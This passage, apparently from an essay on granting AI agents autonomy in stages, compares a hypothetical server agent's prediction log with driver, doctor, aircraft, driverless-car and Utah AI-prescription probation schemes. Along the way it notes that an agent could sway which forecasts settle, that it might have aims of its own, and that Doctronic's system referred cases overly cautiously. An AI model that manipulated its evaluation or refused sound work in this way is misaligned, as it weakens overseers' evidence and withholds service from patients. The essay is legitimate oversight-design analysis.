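Suppose the server agent recommends an action in each of 200 high-stakes cases. The engineer independently chooses the same action in 160 of them, and all 160 go well. That rules out a failure rate above about 2% for cases where the two agree. In the other 40, the engineer chooses a different action, so nobody knows how the agent's choice would have turned out. If all 40 of the agent's choices would have failed, its overall failure rate would have been 20%. The overseer most needs evidence about these 40 cases, because they are the ones where autonomy would have changed the action taken.

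The overseer can learn more by asking the agent to forecast the results of the engineer's action as well as its own. The overseer can then check all 200 forecasts of the engineer's actions against the outcomes, which tests the agent's calibration and discrimination on high-stakes work. The disagreements can be especially informative. If the agent gave 15 of the engineer's changes less than a 50% chance of working, and 10 of them failed, its forecasts probably drew on something the engineer didn't know. The company could ask other engineers to judge the agent's untried recommendations blind, or try them on a test copy. Where the change is easy to reverse, it could also follow the agent's choice in a random sample of cases.

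The engineer should record a decision before seeing the agent's forecast. Otherwise the agent could influence which forecasts settle, and the engineer's agreement would be weaker evidence. The engineer should then see the forecast before acting and be free to change the decision, because the company shouldn't ignore a warning of disaster to keep the experiment clean. The log would keep both decisions.

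Even a settled forecast partly reflects the engineer's skill. If a migration starts to go wrong, an experienced engineer may notice and correct it, and the log will record a success. An agent that correctly predicted this success might not have been able to achieve it alone. The company should therefore also watch the agent carry out some migrations, with an engineer ready to take over, before letting it work unattended.

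## What do probationary licences for drivers, doctors, aircraft and AI systems show?

An engineer who stands by during a database migration, ready to take over, does roughly what a parent does beside a learner driver. Many professions and regulators hand over dangerous work in stages like this, and some of their schemes have run long enough for researchers to measure the effects. None of the licensing schemes below promotes anyone for accurate forecasts. The closest is an aviation rule that lets aircraft fly further from an airport when their engines have a good enough record.

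### Drivers

Graduated driver licensing takes new drivers through two restricted stages, according to *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*. Learners may drive only while a fully licensed driver supervises them. Intermediate drivers may drive alone, but not in the riskiest conditions, such as at night or with young passengers. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports that all 50 American states adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011.

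Drivers usually advance by reaching a certain age, holding a permit for a minimum period, practising for a set number of hours and passing a road test. A state agency decides without a detailed record of how well the learner drives, and it often relies on a parent's word for the practice hours. In many states, a traffic offence can extend the restrictions or suspend the licence.

Graduated licensing still seems to work for the youngest drivers. A Cochrane review by Russell and colleagues (2011) gathered 34 studies from four countries. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of such reviews, says the review found lower crash rates among teenagers for all types of crash. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* pooled five studies and found 19% fewer road accidents, though it rated the evidence as low quality. Stricter laws seem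 to reduce crashes more. In *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, which covered 1996 to 2007, drivers aged 15 to 17 had a 30% lower fatal crash rate under laws rated good than under laws rated poor.

Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) also studied what happened after the restrictions ended. *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, reports that the licensing programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds. If 18-year-olds had twice as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds to begin with, there would be 24 extra crashes for every 26 avoided.

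One possible explanation is that the restrictions stop teenagers from practising in the conditions they will later face alone. Another is that some teenagers wait until 18, when many states let them skip the restricted stages. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people aged 16 to 24. Applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete the graduated stages and driver training, did better in the licence examination than the older applicants, who were exempt. This result fits the second explanation, although people who apply early may differ in other ways.

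Both explanations matter for the server agent. If it changes only timeouts during its probation, it gets no practice at migrations, and its overseer doesn't see how it handles one. If the company's rules exempt some agents from probation, perhaps because a vendor has certified them, teams in a hurry will tend to pick those agents.

The drivers' scheme also suggests that restrictions can prevent harm without measuring anyone's skill. Keeping a 16-year-old off the road at night prevents night-time crashes whether or not the teenager drives well. Similarly, the server agent's early restrictions would protect the company even if the agent's prediction log proved worthless.

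### Doctors

Hospitals have to give trainee doctors more independence before anyone can be sure they are ready. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed deciding this one task at a time. An "entrustable professional activity" is a unit of work, such as admitting a patient with a common illness, that a supervisor can hand over when the trainee is ready. For each activity there are five levels:

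1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts alone, with a supervisor close enough to help quickly.
4. The trainee acts without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A medical trainee might admit patients alone but still need a supervisor in the room for a spinal tap. This is the same idea as giving the server agent separate permissions for timeouts and backups.

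Supervisors provide most of the evidence by watching the trainee work, discussing cases and consulting colleagues. In many training programmes, a committee then makes the formal decision. Demotion can be quick and informal, because a worried supervisor can return to the room.

Supervisors' judgements are not very consistent, however. Some are stricter than others, and each sees the trainee with different patients, so a single rating partly reflects who gave it. Educators also describe "failure to fail", in which supervisors pass trainees they have doubts about, because failing someone takes paperwork and may lead to an appeal. Weller and colleagues (2014) found that ratings of trainee anaesthetists were more reliable when supervisors judged how much supervision the trainee needed than when they used a conventional scale, though a dependable rating still took assessments from several people.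 Researchers know much less about whether patients do better under this system.

For the server agent, this suggests asking several engineers whether they would let it make a given kind of change while they slept, instead of asking one engineer to rate its work out of ten.

Ten Cate's later work also includes humility in trustworthiness: trainees should recognise their limits and ask for help. A supervisor has to infer this from conversation and behaviour. A prediction log could measure part of it directly, because an agent that recognises its limits should give lower probabilities of success to changes that later fail.

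### Aircraft

In 1953, American regulators began requiring twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. This kept them off many ocean routes. In 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing approved aircraft and airlines up to 120 minutes, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180. These permissions are called ETOPS, for extended-range twin-engine operations.

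The permission depends partly on how often engines shut down in flight, counted across every aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. The FAA's current rules set these limits:

| Longest permitted flight to an airport on one engine | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 hours |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
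| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

On the usual route to approval, the world fleet must first accumulate 250,000 engine hours. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would take 250 days to do this. If no engine shut down in that time, the rule of three would rule out a shutdown rate above about 0.012 per 1,000 engine hours, which is low enough for the 180-minute limit. Five shutdowns would put the fleet exactly at that limit, but the true rate could plausibly be twice as high. The FAA therefore also looks at what caused each shutdown and whether the manufacturer has fixed it.

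The airline needs its own approval, which covers its maintenance, crews and planning. If its engine shutdown rate over 12 months rises too high, it must look for common causes and report to the FAA, which can restrict or withdraw the approval.

ETOPS is the closest precedent for a prediction log because a good numerical record brings a defined increase in freedom, and a worse record can take it away. It works so well partly because the FAA counts failures of a single engine, which are fairly common and usually harmless, since an airliner can fly safely on the other. Losing both engines would be a disaster, but it happens far too rarely to serve as a measure.

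Suppose each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two will shut down is about 20/50,000, or 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

(20/50,000) × (3/50,000) ≈ 1 in 42 million flights.

Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 125 million flights without a double engine failure. Counting single-engine shutdowns supports it after 250,000 engine hours, provided that the failures are independent.

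Both engines sometimes fail from a shared cause. In 2001, an Air Transat twin-engine jet on an ETOPS route over the Atlantic leaked fuel after faulty maintenance on one engine. The crew, who had not recognised the leak, fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one, and both engines stopped. The aircraft glided to an airport in the Azores and everyone survived. ETOPS rules limit the risk of shared causes, for instance by restricting when the same mechanic can work on both engines, but they can't remove it.

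It is hard to say how much the thresholds have improved safety, because engines were improving anyway and no comparison group flew under looser rules. The FAA has also accepted other evidence in place of a long service record. In 1995, it approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute routes from the start of airline service, based on its design and an unusually demanding test programme.

### Driverless cars in California

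California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to driverless-car companies in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. It can also suspend these permits. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require 50,000 miles of testing at each testing stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Companies must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules do not change the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies.

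Fifty thousand miles is about 1/5,500 of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed to demonstrate a human-level death rate. Driving that far can reveal common faults, such as a car that often brakes for no reason, but other evidence is needed to show that the car is safe in rare emergencies.

The best-known demotion under the earlier version of this system involved Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it went back to the first stage.

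The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the full video show what happened, but that connection problems may have prevented officials from seeing it clearly. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

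The dispute depended on evidence that Cruise controlled. The 2026 rules reduce this dependence somewhat. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car commits a moving violation, which creates a record of bad driving that the company doesn't write. Companies must also report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, so failures can be calculated as a rate per mile.

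The rules also let the DMV demote a company partially, by restricting its fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. An overseer of an AI agent may hesitate to suspend it entirely over a moderately worrying fault, but can act sooner if a narrower restriction is available, such as blocking its access to the billing database during business hours. The DMV's rules are too new for anyone to know whether they have reduced crashes.

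### AI prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, an AI system made by Doctronic decides whether patients can renew existing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing laws against the company for 12 months. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs, all for chronic conditions. The system can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances.

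The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases for reviewing the system's prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company must report complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and the system went into use around the start of 2026.

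The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change to the requirements for the second phase. Originally, the system could reach that phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. It now needs 250 for each group of drugs, and the office must still approve the move. The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the permitted list. Counting each group separately is similar to keeping a separate record for each class of the server agent's changes.

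Doctors were divided over the trial. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing, called for the trial's immediate suspension. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, and argued that every refill requires clinical judgement because a patient may have new side effects or no longer benefit from the drug. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every decision and that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

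#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the office has begun an independent review. The trial was still in its first phase after seven months.

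A second figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that either the first or a second doctor considered appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also have sent some approved cases to a second doctor.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker might exploit, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

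#### What does agreement measure?

The Doctronic agreement lists how often its system agrees with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. A later trial of Legion's system, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% is well below both thresholds.

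The first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing, so the test is reasonably strict about agreement, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. Even if nobody came to harm in any of the 1,250 cases, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 400.

Another problem with a very high threshold is that doctors don't always agree with one another. The office reported in its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's recommendations as often as with each other. Suppose two doctors, deciding independently and equally likely to be wrong, make the same yes-or-no decision in 91% of cases. Each would then be right about 95% of the time, so even an AI system that was always right would match a doctor in only about 95% of cases. Legion's cases may be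 easier, but if they aren't, its system can reach 98% agreement only if reviewers tend to accept whatever it recommends.

Anthropic's experience with permission prompts suggests that this could easily happen. Utah could check its reviewers by adding some renewals that a doctor should clearly refuse and counting how many they catch.

The office requires companies to treat referral to a doctor as the system working correctly, and it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients. If the system also forecast the probability that a doctor would refuse each renewal, reviewers could spend more time on the doubtful ones, and the state could check whether the system recognised them.

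### Should clinical AI have a licence?

In the autumn, Utah let an AI system start treatments rather than only renew them. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for non-severe acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. Doctors then check a sample each week. Doctors review prescriptions before issue for fewer patients than with Doctronic, although the office considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one. This may be reasonable, since a wrongly prescribed acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly prescribed heart drug.

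These are temporary exemptions for particular products. The slides for the medical board list a more permanent option modelled on a doctor's licence. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then continue to enforce standards. The other three options include clinical trials and supervision by a doctor who works with the system. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

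A licence for a medical AI system would define what the system may do and give patients somewhere to complain, and it could be revoked. But a doctor's licence relies on the same person continuing to practise after the examination and residency. An AI system might change several times a year, and it could treat patients in every clinic at once. Unless each new version repeated part of the residency, the licence would cover a system that nobody had examined.

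Responsibility for mistakes and the role of federal law are also unsettled. In Utah, every AI-issued prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the company must insure itself against claims or set aside its own funds. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility for errors as a doctor. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal trial, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

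### Weather forecasters

Meteorology has the best-known record of scored forecasts of any profession. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965, and in the 1970s Murphy and Winkler found that its forecasters were very well calibrated.

Weather forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning this. A forecaster might make several forecasts a day and learn the results by the next day. Long records showed how often it rained in each place and season, and computer models supplied a starting estimate. Forecasters also couldn't influence the weather to improve their scores.

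Feedback itself probably helped. In an experiment in the Dutch town of Zierikzee, Murphy and Daan gave forecasters an analysis of their first year's probabilities, which had tended to be too high. The second year's forecasts were better calibrated, though the forecasters' extra year of experience may explain some of the improvement.

Good forecasting conditions, such as fast feedback, are not enough if the forecaster has a reason to distort the forecasts. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, had deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain because unexpected rain annoyed viewers, while unexpected sunshine pleased them. The channel had the same fast feedback as the government's forecasters, but it had a commercial incentive to please viewers.

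Smith's DNA agent also received fast feedback, but its predictions did not improve over a run. Unlike a human forecaster, the server agent may not remember last month's mistakes unless the company puts them in its memory or uses them in training.

### Which of these conditions do AI agents share?

The table compares the server agent with these precedents on five conditions that helped to make their records useful.

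| Condition | Precedent | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | A doctor remains the same person; ETOPS approval covers a defined airframe and engine | Lacks it by default, because its model, prompt and tools can change |
| Liability | Drivers and doctors can lose their licences; airlines can lose routes | Has none itself, but its vendor and the company can be liable |
| Independent examiners | State driving examiners; the FAA | Usually lacks them, because the company or vendor judges the record |
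| Known base rates | Decades of data on rain and engine shutdowns | Shares this for routine changes, but not for rare ones |
| Fast feedback | Rain forecasts settle within a day or so | Shares this for page speed, but not for hidden damage |

The company can supply some of what is missing. It can freeze a version of the agent during a trial, much as ETOPS approval applies to a particular aircraft configuration. It can also assign the scoring to a team that gains nothing from the agent's promotion, although an outside examiner could more easily resist pressure from management.

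Personal liability may matter less than it seems. ETOPS works even though the threat of losing a licence can't deter an engine, because the pressure falls on the airline and the manufacturer. Pressure on an AI agent's vendor could work in the same way, except that an agent, unlike an engine, might have aims of its own.

Agents have one clear advantage over drivers and doctors, which is that thousands of copies can work at once. If customers reported faults reliably, a vendor could combine the copies' results into something like the world fleet's engine hours. But a missed fault is also more dangerous, because the agent could make the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas a badly trained doctor harms only their own patients.

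The hardest thing to copy from aviation is its understanding of how small failures relate to disasters. Engineers understand why losing one engine makes losing the other more serious, and they can estimate how often an aircraft will lose both. Nobody has an equally good model of how the server agent's errors about page speed relate to its chance of deleting the only backup.
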